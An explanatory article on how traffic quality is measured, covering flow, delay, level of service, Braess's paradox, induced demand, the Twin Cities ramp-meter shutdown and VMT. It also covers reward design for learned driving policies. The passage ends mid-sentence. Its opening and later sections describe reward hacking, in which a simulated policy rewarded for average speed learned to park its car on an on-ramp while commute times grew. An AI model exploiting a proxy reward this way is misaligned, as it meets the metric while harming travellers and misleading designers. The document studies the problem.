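# Defining good traffic for automated vehicles: how speed and throughput targets go wrong

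## What traffic is measured by, and what a learned policy optimises

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes a driving program trained to raise average speed in a simulated highway merge. The program learned to stop its car on the on-ramp and leave it there. Highway traffic no longer had to slow down for anyone joining, so average speed rose while the person on the ramp got no further.

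Automated vehicles and traffic signals affect everyone on the road, including people in ordinary cars. A car that brakes differently changes how the cars behind it brake, and a signal determines who waits. Anyone who trains software to control vehicles or signals has to express good traffic as a number a computer can calculate. Average speed, vehicles per hour and fuel burned are common choices, but each can improve while travellers end up worse off. Traffic engineers encountered this problem long before anyone trained a driving program, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

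### Flow, density and speed

Flow, or throughput, is the number of vehicles that pass a point per hour, and can be measured with a wire loop in the road surface. Density is the number of vehicles per kilometre of road at one moment, and can be measured from an aerial photograph.

Traffic has two average speeds. Space-mean speed is the average over the vehicles on a stretch of road at one instant, including any that have stopped. Time-mean speed is the average over the vehicles that pass a fixed point, so a car standing still has no effect on it. Suppose half the cars on a road do 90 km/h and half do 30. The space-mean speed is 60 km/h, but three fast cars pass a roadside detector for every slow one, so the time-mean speed is 75. *Traffic Flow Theory*, a review of the field by Maerivoet and De Moor, gives the general rule, which John Wardrop worked out in the 1950s. Time-mean speed exceeds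 space-mean speed by the variance of the speeds divided by the space-mean speed (here 900/60, or 15 km/h).

Flow, density and space-mean speed obey a simple relation:

$$\text{flow} = \text{density} \times \text{speed}$$

The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) explains why flow equals density times space-mean speed in steady traffic. The vehicles that pass a point during a short interval are those close enough upstream to reach it in that time. Their number is the density times the distance traffic covers in the interval, and dividing by the length of the interval gives the flow. The relation fails if time-mean speed is used instead.

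A planner who has only the throughput figure cannot tell free traffic from congestion. A road with 20 vehicles/km moving at 90 km/h carries 1,800 vehicles/h, and so does a road with 60 vehicles/km moving at 30 km/h. Driving ten kilometres takes 6 minutes 40 seconds on the first road and 20 minutes on the second.

Density and speed do not vary independently, because drivers slow down as the car ahead gets closer. The curve that relates flow to density is the fundamental diagram. As cars join an empty road, speed hardly changes and flow climbs, until it reaches a maximum, the road's capacity. Past that point drivers slow down so much that extra cars reduce the flow, which falls to zero when everyone stands bumper to bumper. For a typical motorway lane Maerivoet and De Moor put the peak at about 2,000 vehicles/h and 25 vehicles/km, and the standstill at about 140 vehicles/km. So 20 vehicles/km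 is on the free side of the peak and 60 is well into congestion. (A real lane with 60 vehicles/km would probably carry less than 1,800 an hour. A straight line from the peak to the standstill gives about 1,400.)

The early evidence for the curve was weak. In 1935, Greenshields drew speed as a straight line against density from seven measurements. Six came from free-flowing traffic, and the only congested one came from a different road on a different day.

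### Which vehicles count

A flow figure belongs to a point and a density figure to an instant, which is awkward when the data are the complete paths of thousands of cars. In 1965 Leslie Edie proposed definitions that work for any region *A* of road and time, say two kilometres of motorway between 8:00 and 8:06. Add up the distance *d*(*A*) that all vehicles travel inside the region and the time *t*(*A*) they spend there. Then, with |*A*| for the region's length times its duration:

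$$\text{flow} = \frac{d(A)}{|A|}, \qquad \text{density} = \frac{t(A)}{|A|}, \qquad \text{speed} = \frac{d(A)}{t(A)}$$

The sums are calculated separately for each vehicle. *Scalable analysis of stop-and-go waves* (2024) points out that this lets a computer process a large set of recorded paths in parallel.

The two kilometres and six minutes make an area of 0.2 kilometre-hours. If the vehicles there together cover 360 km in 4 hours of combined driving, flow is 1,800 vehicles/h, density is 20 vehicles/km and speed is 90 km/h. Ten more cars standing on an on-ramp for the whole six minutes would add one hour and no distance. Speed is still 90 km/h if the region covers only the motorway, but falls to 360/5, or 72 km/h, if it includes the ramp. The traffic is the same in both calculations, so the choice of region determines whether the ten drivers' waiting time is counted.

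Pan and colleagues call the general mistake a misspecification of scope. They give the example of a city that monitors speed only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets.

Even when the region includes every vehicle, its shape affects the result. Edie's definitions assume that traffic in the region is steady and uniform, but a region that straddles the edge of a jam mixes moving cars with stopped ones. Stop-and-go waves, bands of slow traffic that form as drivers brake and accelerate in turn, travel backwards along the road at 10–20 km/h, so a rectangular block of road and time tends to cut across them. *Constructing the fundamental diagrams of traffic flow from large-scale vehicle trajectory data* (He and Wu, 2025) instead uses narrow parallelograms slanted to run along the waves, and keeps the ones in which speed varies least. On recorded paths from 2 km of expressway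 in Osaka and 640 m of US-101 in Los Angeles, this method produced the congested half of the fundamental diagram, which the traditional method, with an imaginary detector every 100 m and averages over 30 seconds, failed to produce from the same paths. The analyst still has to supply the wave speed. When He and Wu set it at 10 km/h, where the recordings showed about 15, the resulting diagram implied waves slower than the ones in the data.

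### Delay and total time spent

Travellers mostly care how long a trip takes. Delay is the extra time compared with the same trip on an uncongested road, and it too needs a baseline. Maerivoet and De Moor mention two common ones: the travel time in free flow, and the travel time when the road carries its maximum flow. The 20-minute trip above has a delay of 14 minutes if the baseline is a free-flow speed of 100 km/h, and 12.5 minutes if it is 80 km/h, a plausible speed at capacity.

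A stopped car adds a zero to the average speed at each moment, whether it has been stopped for a minute or an hour, but its delay and trip time keep growing. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), which reuses the ramp merge, describes commute times there as rising infinitely.

For a whole network the matching quantity is total time spent: count the vehicles present at each time step, add up the counts, and multiply by the length of the step. Papageorgiou, Diakaki and colleagues (2003), in *Review of Road Traffic Control Strategies*, show what minimising it amounts to. The number of vehicles present equals the number at the start, plus arrivals, minus exits. If control measures do not affect arrivals, then exits are the only term that a controller can change, and a vehicle that leaves at step *i* of *K* drops out of all the counts that remain. Minimising total time spent is therefore the same as maximising

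$$\sum_i (K-i)\, s_i$$

where *s*ᵢ is the exit flow at step *i*. Early exits count for more than late ones. A plain count of exits over the day ignores that timing, so two control schemes can have equal throughput by evening and very different amounts of waiting.

Under Little's law, the average number of vehicles in a system in steady state equals the rate at which they leave multiplied by the average time each spends inside. The law is usually written with the arrival rate, which is the same in steady state. *Little's Law* (Little and Graves, 2008) applies it to the toll booths of a Boston tunnel. If 3,600 vehicles arrive per hour and an average of 20 are at the booths, each spends an average of 20 seconds there. According to *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011), the law holds because anything counted in a queue is also accumulating waiting time at that moment,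 so the total waiting time can be used to calculate both the average number in the queue and the average wait.

On the ten-kilometre road, a flow of 1,800 vehicles/h with a trip time of 6 minutes 40 seconds means 200 vehicles are present. At the same flow, a trip time of 20 minutes means 600. Little remarks that some managers want high throughput, others short waits and others few items in the system. Little's law relates these three quantities but does not determine how to trade them off.

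*Derivation of a Fundamental Diagram for Urban Traffic Flow* (2008) applies the law to city streets on the condition that queues are not systematically growing or shrinking. This steady-state condition fails behind a blocked ramp, where the queue grows. An average trip time that counts only cars that have finished their trips then leaves out the cars that are stuck.

It can still be right to hold cars on a ramp. Ramp metering, a standard technique in which a signal releases cars onto the motorway a few at a time, can reduce total time spent, even including the wait on the ramp. This is because the flow out of the front of a jam is below capacity, by some 5–10% according to Papageorgiou and colleagues. In their example, demand is 20% above capacity and the drop is 5%. Without metering, the number of waiting vehicles grows each hour by 25% of an hour's capacity. With metering that keeps the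 motorway at full flow, it grows by 20%, which means a fifth less waiting.

The measured benefit of ramp metering depends on whether the time spent waiting on the ramps is counted. Chen and colleagues measured a motorway's efficiency by dividing the distance vehicles travel by the time they take and comparing the result with 60 mph, and they recommended metering to improve it. Maerivoet and De Moor object that this argument neglects the time of the vehicles held back on the ramps. Chen and colleagues' answer was to shift some trips out of the peak, but Maerivoet and De Moor thought this only confirmed that demand had exceeded capacity.

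### What a learned policy optimises

Maerivoet and De Moor describe early traffic engineering as a practical discipline that relied mostly on its practitioners' common sense. An engineer told to keep the motorway moving can use common sense to see that an hour's wait on the ramp is a failure, even if the instructions don't say so. If the speed figures look excellent but complaints keep coming, the engineer changes the plan.

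Papageorgiou and colleagues describe traffic control as a loop in which sensors measure the traffic and a control strategy sets the signals to achieve "prespecified goals". Either a human operator or an algorithm can do the strategy's job, but only the human can work with a vague goal, because an algorithm needs the goal written as a formula.

Reinforcement learning produces such an algorithm by trial and error. A policy is a rule that turns observations into actions, and these days it is usually a neural network. In Pan and colleagues' merge, the observations were the position and speed of each controlled car and of the cars directly ahead of it and behind it, and the action was how hard to accelerate or brake. After each action the simulator returns a number, the reward. Training repeats the simulation many times and adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more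 likely. The target is the expected total

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where π is the policy, *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, and the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. So a reward that registers a delay only when the trip ends may have little influence on what a car does at the start.

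Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the central idea as specifying the agent's goal rather than exactly how it should behave. *MLREF* (2026), a paper on designing rewards with language models, claims that the reward entirely determines the behaviour a policy learns, because it is the only task-specific part of the objective. That is too strong, since Pan and colleagues got different behaviour from the same reward by changing the size of the network. But if a designer leaves something they care about out of the reward, training gives the policy no incentive to preserve it.

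*Z-Merge* (2025), a system for merging from on-ramps, illustrates how much a reward has to include. Its reward penalises collisions, following so closely that a crash is less than 1.2 seconds away, actions that lengthen queues, and needless lane changes. Human drivers know without being told not to stand at the end of a merging lane, but the reward discourages this with a "deadlock penalty" that grows as a car nears the end.

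Designers often reward a proxy, a quantity that is easier to measure or optimise than the thing they want. The true objective is the outcome a study treats as the real aim, which researchers use to judge the finished policy but not to train it. In the ramp merge, the proxy was average speed and the true objective was average commute time. "True" is relative here, because somebody chose that formula too. When a policy raises the proxy in a way that worsens the true objective, researchers call it reward hacking.

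Most of this work happens in simulation, where the human drivers are formulas too. The usual one is the Intelligent Driver Model, which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, set out in 2000. It gives a car's acceleration as

$$\dot v = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{4}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

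Here *v* is the car's speed, *s* is the gap to the car ahead and Δ*v* is how fast that gap is closing. The first part of the bracket makes the driver speed up towards a preferred speed *v*₀. The last part makes the driver brake when the gap is small compared with the desired gap *s*\*, which is a standstill distance *s*₀, plus the distance the car covers in *T* seconds, plus a margin that grows with Δ*v*. Treiber and colleagues used a preferred speed of 120 km/h, a *T* of 1.6 seconds, a maximum acceleration *a* of 0.73 m/s² and a comfortable braking rate *b* of 1.67 m/s².

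A driver with a standstill distance of about 2 m keeps about 15 m from the car ahead in steady traffic at 30 km/h. If cars are 5 m long, that gives about 49 vehicles/km and a flow of roughly 1,470 vehicles/h. Repeating the calculation at other speeds gives the full fundamental diagram, so the driving rule determines the capacity of the simulated road.

The model has decent empirical support for what it covers. Treiber and colleagues studied about 100 traffic breakdowns, mostly on German motorways, and reproduced the main kinds of congestion by varying only *T*, though the match was qualitative. The model has a single lane, so simulators need separate rules for changing lanes. It also has no accidents, and in this study all drivers were identical. A simulated driver behind a stopped car waits until the simulation ends, whereas a real driver would sound the horn, drive around it or call the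 police. The ramp result is good evidence about what the reward favours, but much weaker evidence about what would happen on a real ramp.

### Goodhart's law

Proxies caused problems before machine learning. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". One such regularity in traffic is that high average speeds and short travel times go together on ordinary days, because light traffic produces both.

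*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which the link between a measure and a goal can fail. Its examples include wind speeds and school tests, but each of the four has a traffic equivalent.

- Regressional: choosing the highest score also means choosing the largest error. If a city tests fifty signal plans for one morning each and keeps the fastest, it has partly chosen the luckiest morning.
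- Extremal: at extreme values of the measure, conditions differ from the ones in which people observed the link. The highest average speed of all belongs to a nearly empty road, with everybody else waiting outside it.
- Causal: acting on the measure changes its connection to the goal. Few cars over a junction's detectors usually means light traffic, but a signal upstream can produce the same reading by holding cars back.
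- Adversarial: someone else, with different aims, exploits the measure. A haulage firm that learns that a junction gives green to the longest queue can send its lorries there in convoys.

The stopped car on the ramp best fits the causal kind, though it is also partly extremal, and Manheim and Garrabrant note that the kinds often occur together. They regard the regressional kind as unavoidable for any inexact measure. If luck varies as much between signal plans as real quality does, then on average half of the winning plan's lead over the others is luck, and a city can reduce that share by testing the plans on more mornings. More mornings of ordinary data would not have helped with the ramp, because ordinary drivers do not stop there permanently.

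## How planners chose and replaced their measures of good traffic, 1965 to 2020

American road engineers of the 1950s worked mainly with capacity, the maximum flow a road can carry, but by 1965 this no longer satisfied them. City drivers wanted more dependable and better-quality journeys, according to a Texas Transportation Institute document from that year, and a road running at capacity can still give its users an unpleasant trip. The 1965 edition of the *Highway Capacity Manual*, the standard American reference on how much traffic a road can take, introduced level of service, which grades conditions for the traveller from A (best) to F (worst).

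### Level of service

According to the National Academies' *Traffic Capacity Level of Service* (2025), a review of how American states use the letter grades, the current manual grades a freeway (motorway) by density, a city street by speed, and a junction by control delay, the average time that the signal or stop sign adds to each vehicle's trip. Drivers' opinions played little part in the grades for decades. *Level of Service*, a paper on the history of the grades, reports that the edition expected in 2010 was to be the first to include material directly related to users' perceptions.

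On a freeway, good grades conflict with high throughput. According to teaching material from the University of Idaho, the limit of grade E is 45 cars per mile in each lane, or 28 per kilometre. At 50 mph, that density gives 45 × 50 = 2,250 cars an hour, which is the lane's capacity, so maximum flow earns the second-worst grade. Planners usually design for C or D, which road users find more acceptable, so they pay for capacity that they hope drivers won't use. An A requires a fairly empty road. Transportation for America, an advocacy group critical of the grades, points out that many streets in Toledo and other Rust Belt cities get an A.

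The grades affect what gets built because state agencies use them as minimum standards. The National Academies found that 28 states had published their own guidance on using them. Florida, New York and Washington, among others, aim for at least a D in cities and a C in rural areas. Maryland requires a remedy if a new development would push an acceptable junction below D. In Illinois, a forecast of E or F can justify replacing a junction with an interchange. No federal rule ever required states to set minimum grades, as the Federal Highway Administration confirmed in a 2016 memo.

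The pass mark usually applies to the peak, often to its busiest 15 minutes, and to the traffic engineers forecast 20 years ahead. Transportation for America complains that a street can therefore fail even if it is nearly empty for 23 and a half hours a day. Under the manual, a junction with signals gets an F when the average wait exceeds 80 seconds. Suppose 1,000 cars wait 90 seconds each in the busiest half-hour, and the day's other 9,000 cars wait 8 seconds each. The whole day's average is about 16 seconds, which would be a B, but the junction gets an F for its busiest half-hour. If the city adds a lane to fix this, pedestrians have a wider road to cross all day.

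### Braess's paradox

A grade covers one junction or one stretch of road, and improving these one at a time may not improve the whole network. In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road to a network can make every trip take longer.

*Braess' Paradox* (Futility Closet, 2016) gives the standard example, in which 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End, either through A or through B. The road from Start to A takes *T*/100 minutes when *T* drivers use it, and so does the road from B to End. The other two roads, from A to End and from Start to B, take 45 minutes regardless of traffic. The drivers split evenly, and each trip takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

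Now the city builds a link from A to B that takes no time at all. The first driver to try it spends 20 minutes reaching A and 20 minutes getting from B to End, and saves 25 minutes, so others follow. Even with all 4,000 drivers on it, the road from Start to A takes only 40 minutes, so it is always faster than the 45-minute road to B. The same is true of the road from B to End, so everyone ends up taking Start–A–B–End, which takes 40 + 0 + 40 = 80 minutes. The Heidelberg Experimental Geometry Lab's *Braess's Paradox as a Routing Problem* calculates that a driver who goes back to an old route needs 85 minutes, so nobody has a reason to switch.

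This outcome is a user optimum, meaning that no driver can shorten their own trip by changing route alone. A system optimum is the pattern that minimises everyone's total travel time. If *x* drivers take the link and the rest split evenly between the old routes, each congestible road carries 2,000 + *x*/2 drivers and the total is

$$2\cdot\frac{(2000+x/2)^2}{100} + 45\,(4000-x)$$

The total is smallest at *x* = 500, where the average trip takes 64.7 minutes, only 19 seconds less than before the city built the link. The 500 drivers on the link take 45 minutes, while the other 3,500 take 67.5, which is longer than they took before. Any one of the 3,500 could save 22.5 minutes by switching to the link.

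The two optima differ because drivers ignore the delay they cause other people. One more car on a congestible road with *T* drivers adds a hundredth of a minute to each of their trips, or *T*/100 minutes in all, which equals the driver's own time on that road. A toll worth 22.5 minutes on each congestible road would make drivers take this delay into account. Travel time plus tolls would then be worth 90 minutes on every route, so the system optimum would be stable.

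A count of arrivals would miss the problem, since 4,000 people reach End with or without the link. The example does not show how often the paradox occurs in real cities. It requires particular travel times, and Nagurney and Nagurney (2020), in *The Braess Paradox*, stress that it occurs only where users choose their routes independently. A single operator directing all 4,000 cars could leave the link unused. Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, call such cases "pathological" and set them aside in a footnote. They study how a new road can change the number of people who drive, which the example leaves out.

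### Induced demand

In 1962 the economist Anthony Downs argued that widening a busy freeway would speed up rush-hour traffic only briefly. Faster traffic attracts people who used to take other routes, travel at other times or use other modes, and they keep coming until the speed advantage is gone. In *Induced Travel Estimation Revisited*, a review of the research for California's planners, Manville (2024) notes that this argument works even if nobody drives an extra mile. Most of the later research is about the separate question of whether people also drive more in total.

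Researchers express the answer as an elasticity. An elasticity of 1 means that 10% more lane-kilometres lead to 10% more driving, so each lane ends up with as much traffic as before. Earlier studies of counties, metropolitan areas and states mostly found elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. Those figures were hard to interpret because governments don't build roads at random. The estimates are too high if governments build where they expect growth, since some of the extra driving would have happened anyway, and too low if they build to help declining cities.

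Duranton and Turner estimated the elasticity of driving with respect to road supply, using data on interstate highways in 228 American metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003. Comparing cities with one another, and allowing for population and geography, gave 0.86. Comparing each city's changes over time gave 1.00. To find differences in road supply unrelated to recent demand, they then used three old maps: explorers' routes from 1835 to 1850, railways in 1898, and the government's 1947 highway plan. All three help to predict where interstates run today. They isolate the effect of the roads themselves if, among cities of similar size and geography, the old routes and plans affect modern driving only through the roads. This method gave 1.03, with a margin of error of 0.21.

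Most of the extra traffic was new. Duranton and Turner estimated that 19–29% of it was commercial trucks, 9–39% was more driving by households, 5–21% came from people moving to the area, and at most 10% was diverted from other roads. They also found no evidence that more public transport reduces driving.

Manville lists later studies that reached similar figures by different methods. Hu and Zhang found an elasticity slightly above 1 across 93 Japanese urban areas, and Garcia-López and colleagues found about the same across 545 European cities. Graham and colleagues got 1 for American urban areas by matching similar places. Hymel also got about 1 for American states, using the seniority of their members on congressional transport committees to predict which states would receive roads. Chang, Indra and Maiti (2020), in *Does building highways reduce traffic congestion?*, asked whether cities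 respond differently. Manville reports that in the version they published in 2023, the elasticity ranged from about 0.8 in the most congested areas to 1.45, but the 0.8 figure was not statistically distinguishable from 1.

Sceptics often cite two older papers. Cervero (2002) studied 24 freeway widenings in California and attributed an elasticity of only about 0.4 to the new lanes. Mokhtarian and colleagues (2002) compared 18 widened stretches with similar ones nearby and found no induced traffic. Manville finds neither convincing, with good reason. Both papers looked for induced traffic only on the widened corridors, so they would miss new driving on the roads that other drivers had left for the widened ones. Nineteen of Cervero's 24 projects were parts of larger widenings in just four counties. Mokhtarian and colleagues' traffic counts began in 1976, when most of the 18 widenings were already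 complete, so the study had no proper "before" period.

Practitioners still disagree about this, and a lot of money depends on the answer. On an expert panel that Manville chaired in 2023, academics mostly accepted an elasticity of 1, while many practitioners did not. California's preferred calculator, which uses an elasticity of 1, predicts 100 million extra vehicle miles a year from 20 new lane-miles in the Riverside–San Bernardino area. A conventional travel model predicted 7.4 million from 16 lane-miles of toll and carpool lanes in neighbouring Orange County. The first prediction is about eleven times the second per lane-mile, and differences between the places and the lanes are unlikely to explain all of that gap. Conventional models tend to underestimate induced driving because few of them account for how faster roads change where people live or how often they travel. The UC Davis Institute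 of Transportation Studies' *Let's be Honest About Highway Expansions* warns that models that underestimate induced driving also overestimate how much a new road will relieve congestion.

An elasticity of 1 concerns the amount of traffic, so it doesn't by itself prove that widening roads fails to reduce congestion. Researchers used traffic as a proxy for congestion because they had few records of speed across whole cities. Anas (2025), in *Downs's Law Revisited*, argues from economic theory that new roads both increase the distance people travel and lower congestion. Direct evidence on speed is mixed. One study that Manville cites found that speeds in urban California rose after roadworks but returned to their earlier level within about a year. Another found that widened highways between Dutch cities stayed faster for six years, and valued the gain at about 40% of what the widening cost.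 The evidence on interstates also may not apply to smaller streets. Noland (2025), in *Measuring Induced Travel Elasticities Associated with Local Roads from Trip Generation*, knew of no published research on those streets.

Even if a widened road fills up, the new trips benefit the people who make them. Planners miss that benefit if they measure only delay, but if they measure only throughput, they count every new trip as a success no matter how much it harms everyone else.

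### The Minneapolis–St Paul ramp meters

In 2000 the Minnesota legislature had the state turn off the roughly 430 ramp meters on the freeways around Minneapolis and St Paul, known as the Twin Cities, and measure what happened. Many drivers thought the waits were too long and doubted that the meters did any good. Streets.mn's *Ramp Meter at I-35W* (2014) describes the meters as the transport issue of the year there. The shutdown was close to a controlled experiment on a whole road network, which is rare.

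The consultants' report, *Twin Cities Ramp Meter Evaluation* (Cambridge Systematics, 2001), compares five weeks with the ramp meters on, starting on 11 September, with five weeks with them off, starting in late October. Detailed measurements covered four freeway corridors. Without metering, freeway volume fell by 9%, and throughput at the busiest times fell by 14%. A trip of about nine miles took 14.5 minutes instead of 12.

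Peak-period crashes on the metered freeways rose from 261 to 476. Minnesota usually has more crashes in late autumn because of darkness and bad weather, and the consultants would have expected 377 based on earlier years. The actual number was 26% higher than that. Sideswipes tripled, which makes sense if cars were merging in bunches rather than one at a time.

All of this favours the meters, but the average wait at a metered ramp had been 2.3 minutes, and the shutdown practically eliminated it. So drivers who had used those ramps lost 2.5 minutes on the freeway and got 2.3 back. In the consultants' estimate of the meters' yearly benefits for the whole region, average travel time hardly matters:

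| Effect of having the meters on | Amount per year | Value per year |
|---|---|---|
| Average travel time | 25,121 hours saved | $0.2 million |
| Unexpected delay | 2.6 million hours saved | $25.4 million |
| Crashes | 1,041 avoided | $18.2 million |
| Emissions | 1,161 tons avoided | $4.1 million |
| Fuel | 5.5 million gallons extra | −$8.0 million |

Average travel time accounts for less than 1% of the $40 million total. Someone who judged the meters by average trip time alone would have concluded that they made almost no difference, and someone who judged them by fuel would have switched them off. The fuel figure is doubtful, though, because the consultants calculated it from average speeds and ignored the extra braking and accelerating in unmetered traffic. Evaluations in four other areas found that metering saved about 6–13% of fuel.

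The experiment had no comparison city, and its seasonal correction for crashes assumes that autumn 2000 was ordinary. It also isn't clear where the missing 9% of traffic went. Traffic on the parallel main roads in the study did not change significantly, so the consultants thought the drivers had probably moved to other times of day or to local streets that nobody was observing.

Drivers who complained about the ramp meters had a reasonable case. They remembered waiting five or six minutes, which was accurate for the peak hour but about double the average for the whole peak period. Only 54% of peak travellers in the test corridors routinely met a working meter. The rest included people who joined the freeway beyond the metered area and got the faster traffic without the wait. During the shutdown, people with the longest trips were the most likely to think that traffic had got worse, while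 drivers on I-35W, one of the four test corridors, tended to think their trips had become shorter.

The state loosened its old metering rules by shortening the hours, letting the signals turn green sooner and leaving several meters off. The consultants recommended a "new balance" that would weigh freeway efficiency against safety and the ramp queues the public would accept. A follow-up study found that freeway travel times rose by 5–10% between 2000 and 2001. Yet over the same period, the share of commuters who wanted the meters permanently removed fell from 21% to about 14%, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Mn/DOT Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2002). Ramp waits evidently mattered to people in a way that average trip time did not reflect. In March 2002 the state began to automate the timing, starting with 30% of the meters in the study area. According to the U.S. Department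 of Transportation, the new system collected detector data every 30 seconds and adjusted the meters to freeway traffic and ramp queue length.

### Counting people instead of vehicles

Ramp queues, freeway speeds and level of service all treat a full bus as one vehicle. Person throughput instead counts the people who pass a point per hour. The Center for American Progress' *The Danger of Measuring Roadway Congestion Wrong* argues for this measure using a bus lane on Wilshire Boulevard in Los Angeles. As an ordinary lane, it could carry at most 800 vehicles an hour, or about 1,050 people. As a bus lane, it carries 1,500 people an hour on 30 buses averaging 50 people each.

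But a traffic study forecast that the change would increase delay for drivers at 21 junctions, and the city found no way to fully fix the problem at nine of them. A draft federal rule at the time would have counted that delay against Los Angeles and given it no credit for the bus passengers. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, wanted the rule to adjust for the driving that buses prevent.

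The Wilshire result depends on how full the buses are. With about 35 people on each, the bus lane would carry no more people than the car lane did. Person throughput also doesn't include waiting time at the stop or journey time. It doesn't necessarily favour buses, either. According to The New Atlantis' *If You Build It, Will They Come?*, Texas justifies widening Interstate 35 through Austin partly because the road could then carry 33,600 people an hour, up from 13,500.

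### Access to destinations

Most people travel to get somewhere, so some planners prefer to measure accessibility, the number of jobs, shops or other destinations that a person can reach in a given time. Brookings' *Rethinking urban traffic congestion to put people first* quotes a comparison by the transport researcher David Levinson. He estimates that Manhattan in New York is 20 times as accessible as Manhattan, Kansas, although traffic in New York moves at most half as fast. Halving the speed halves the distance a person can cover, which cuts the area within reach to a quarter. To be 20 times as accessible, New York therefore needs roughly 80 times as many destinations per square kilometre, a difference that no plausible increase in speed could make up for in Kansas.

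An accessibility figure still depends on whose access the planner measures. A count of jobs within 30 minutes by car is irrelevant to someone without a car, and a count of all jobs includes many that a given person could never get. A fixed cut-off also distorts the count. With a 30-minute limit, shortening a trip from 31 minutes to 29 adds every job at the far end, but shortening one from 60 minutes to 40 adds none. People who live beside the road get the noise and exhaust regardless of how many jobs its users can reach.

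### California's switch to vehicle miles travelled

California made the most radical change. A 2013 law, SB 743, required the state to stop using level of service to judge the environmental impact of new projects. Its replacement, vehicle miles travelled (VMT), measures the total distance that vehicles drive and has applied statewide since July 2020. A project likely to increase driving now has to offset the increase or have difficulty getting approval.

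For new buildings, the change from level of service to VMT corrected a fault. Under level of service, flats beside a busy downtown junction may lower its grade, even if many of the residents walk to work. The same number of homes on the edge of the city can pass easily because the roads there are empty, although the residents drive long distances every day. Using VMT penalises the homes on the edge of the city instead, because it measures how far people drive.

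Manville agrees that VMT is usually the better measure for new development but, citing Goodhart's law, he objects to treating it as pollution, which is how the state's transport department describes it. VMT rises when a poor family buys its first car and can reach better jobs, and it falls in a recession. A mile in a full electric car at night counts the same as a mile in a petrol car with one occupant at rush hour, or in an empty robotaxi. VMT can also fall, and so appear to improve, when traffic jams, since a badly jammed freeway lane may carry only about half as many vehicles an hour as a flowing one.

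Manville borrows an example from the planning scholar Brian Taylor to show the problem with counting all new driving as a harm. Under that measure, two new lanes blocked by boulders rank higher than the same lanes open to traffic with a toll. A more practical problem is that agencies can offset a new road by paying for light rail or affordable housing. Manville finds little evidence that light rail reduces driving, and he thinks market-rate housing near public transport would reduce it more than affordable housing does, since richer people drive more. The state could therefore end up with the road, the extra driving and an offset that does little to reduce driving. He would prefer to charge drivers directly for congestion and pollution, which discourages harmful miles but not useful ones, though he concedes that such charges are unpopular.

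### The case for keeping delay

Operators can't use any of these replacements to determine whether traffic is moving. VMT can fall because people have moved closer to work or because they are stuck in traffic, and person throughput, like vehicle throughput, can be the same on a fast road and a slow one. Delay measures the difference directly. Operators can also change delay quickly, unlike the distance between homes and jobs, and this is one reason delay remains a standard target for signal timing.

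Delay also does harm. Brookings, while arguing for accessibility, acknowledges that freight depends on reliable schedules and that idling cars waste fuel. Many people cannot escape congestion by moving, because housing near their work costs too much or because a household's two earners work in different parts of the city. In the Twin Cities, the largest benefit of the ramp meters was a reduction in unexpected delay, which neither VMT nor a count of reachable jobs based on average travel times would have included.

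Much of what went wrong with level of service came from the way planners used delay. They measured it in the worst minutes of the day, averaged it over vehicles and set a pass mark for each junction separately. Measuring it per person, over the whole day and across the network, including the ramps, would remove most of those faults, but two would remain. Delay doesn't count the time a trip takes on an empty road, so an hour's drive without traffic has no delay, while a 10-minute trip that takes 15 minutes has five minutes of it. It also leaves out people who have given up on a trip because the traffic is so bad.

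## Average speed as the reward for the first learned driving policies, 2017 to 2021

The researchers who first trained automated cars to improve traffic mostly rewarded them for average speed. Much of this work used Flow (Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2017), software that connects SUMO, an open-source program that simulates each vehicle individually, to libraries of reinforcement learning algorithms. A researcher chooses a road layout, decides which vehicles the policy controls and what they can observe, and writes a reward. The remaining vehicles follow a formula for human driving, usually the Intelligent Driver Model.

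### Why speed works on a ring

Wu and colleagues' main test was a single-lane ring road with 22 cars, one of them automated. When simulated humans drive all 22, stop-and-go waves form even without an obstacle. The automated car could observe only its own speed, the gap ahead and how fast that gap was changing. Its reward was the average speed of all 22 cars, minus a penalty for accelerating and braking.

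The learned policy removed the waves. On a ring 260 m long, it brought traffic close to 4.82 m/s, the highest speed that all the cars can hold steadily. Twenty-two cars, each 5 m long, leave gaps of 260/22 − 5 = 6.8 m. The simulated drivers keep a gap of 2 m plus the distance they cover in one second, so they settle at 4.8 m/s. A hand-designed controller from an earlier field test reached 4.15 m/s.

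Average speed is a reasonable measure here because the number of cars and the length of the road never change. Density stays at about 85 vehicles/km, and flow is density times speed, so any increase in speed raises flow by the same proportion. At 4.82 m/s, about 1,470 vehicles/h pass any point on the ring and a lap takes 54 seconds. A policy can't raise the average by keeping cars out, since all 22 are already on the ring. It also can't stop the automated car to benefit the others, because they would all have to stop behind it.

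Even on a closed ring, average speed is an incomplete measure of good driving. When Wu and colleagues put 11 automated cars in a row on a 230 m ring, average speed settled at 4.44 m/s, above the maximum of 3.45 m/s for human drivers at that density. The automated cars had learned to follow each other more closely than the human driver model does. Average speed doesn't reflect whether passengers would accept those gaps or whether the gaps would be safe on a wet road.

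### The Flow benchmarks and their reward

Vinitsky, Kreidieh and colleagues (2018) released four standard test problems in *Benchmarks for reinforcement learning in mixed-autonomy traffic*, so that researchers could compare algorithms on the same tasks. One is a closed figure-eight track. The other three are open networks, which vehicles enter and leave as they do on most roads: a highway with an on-ramp, a grid of streets with signals, and a bottleneck modelled on the Bay Bridge between Oakland and San Francisco. Vinitsky's 2022 dissertation, *From sim-to-real*, reprints all four in detail.

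The reward for the on-ramp merge is

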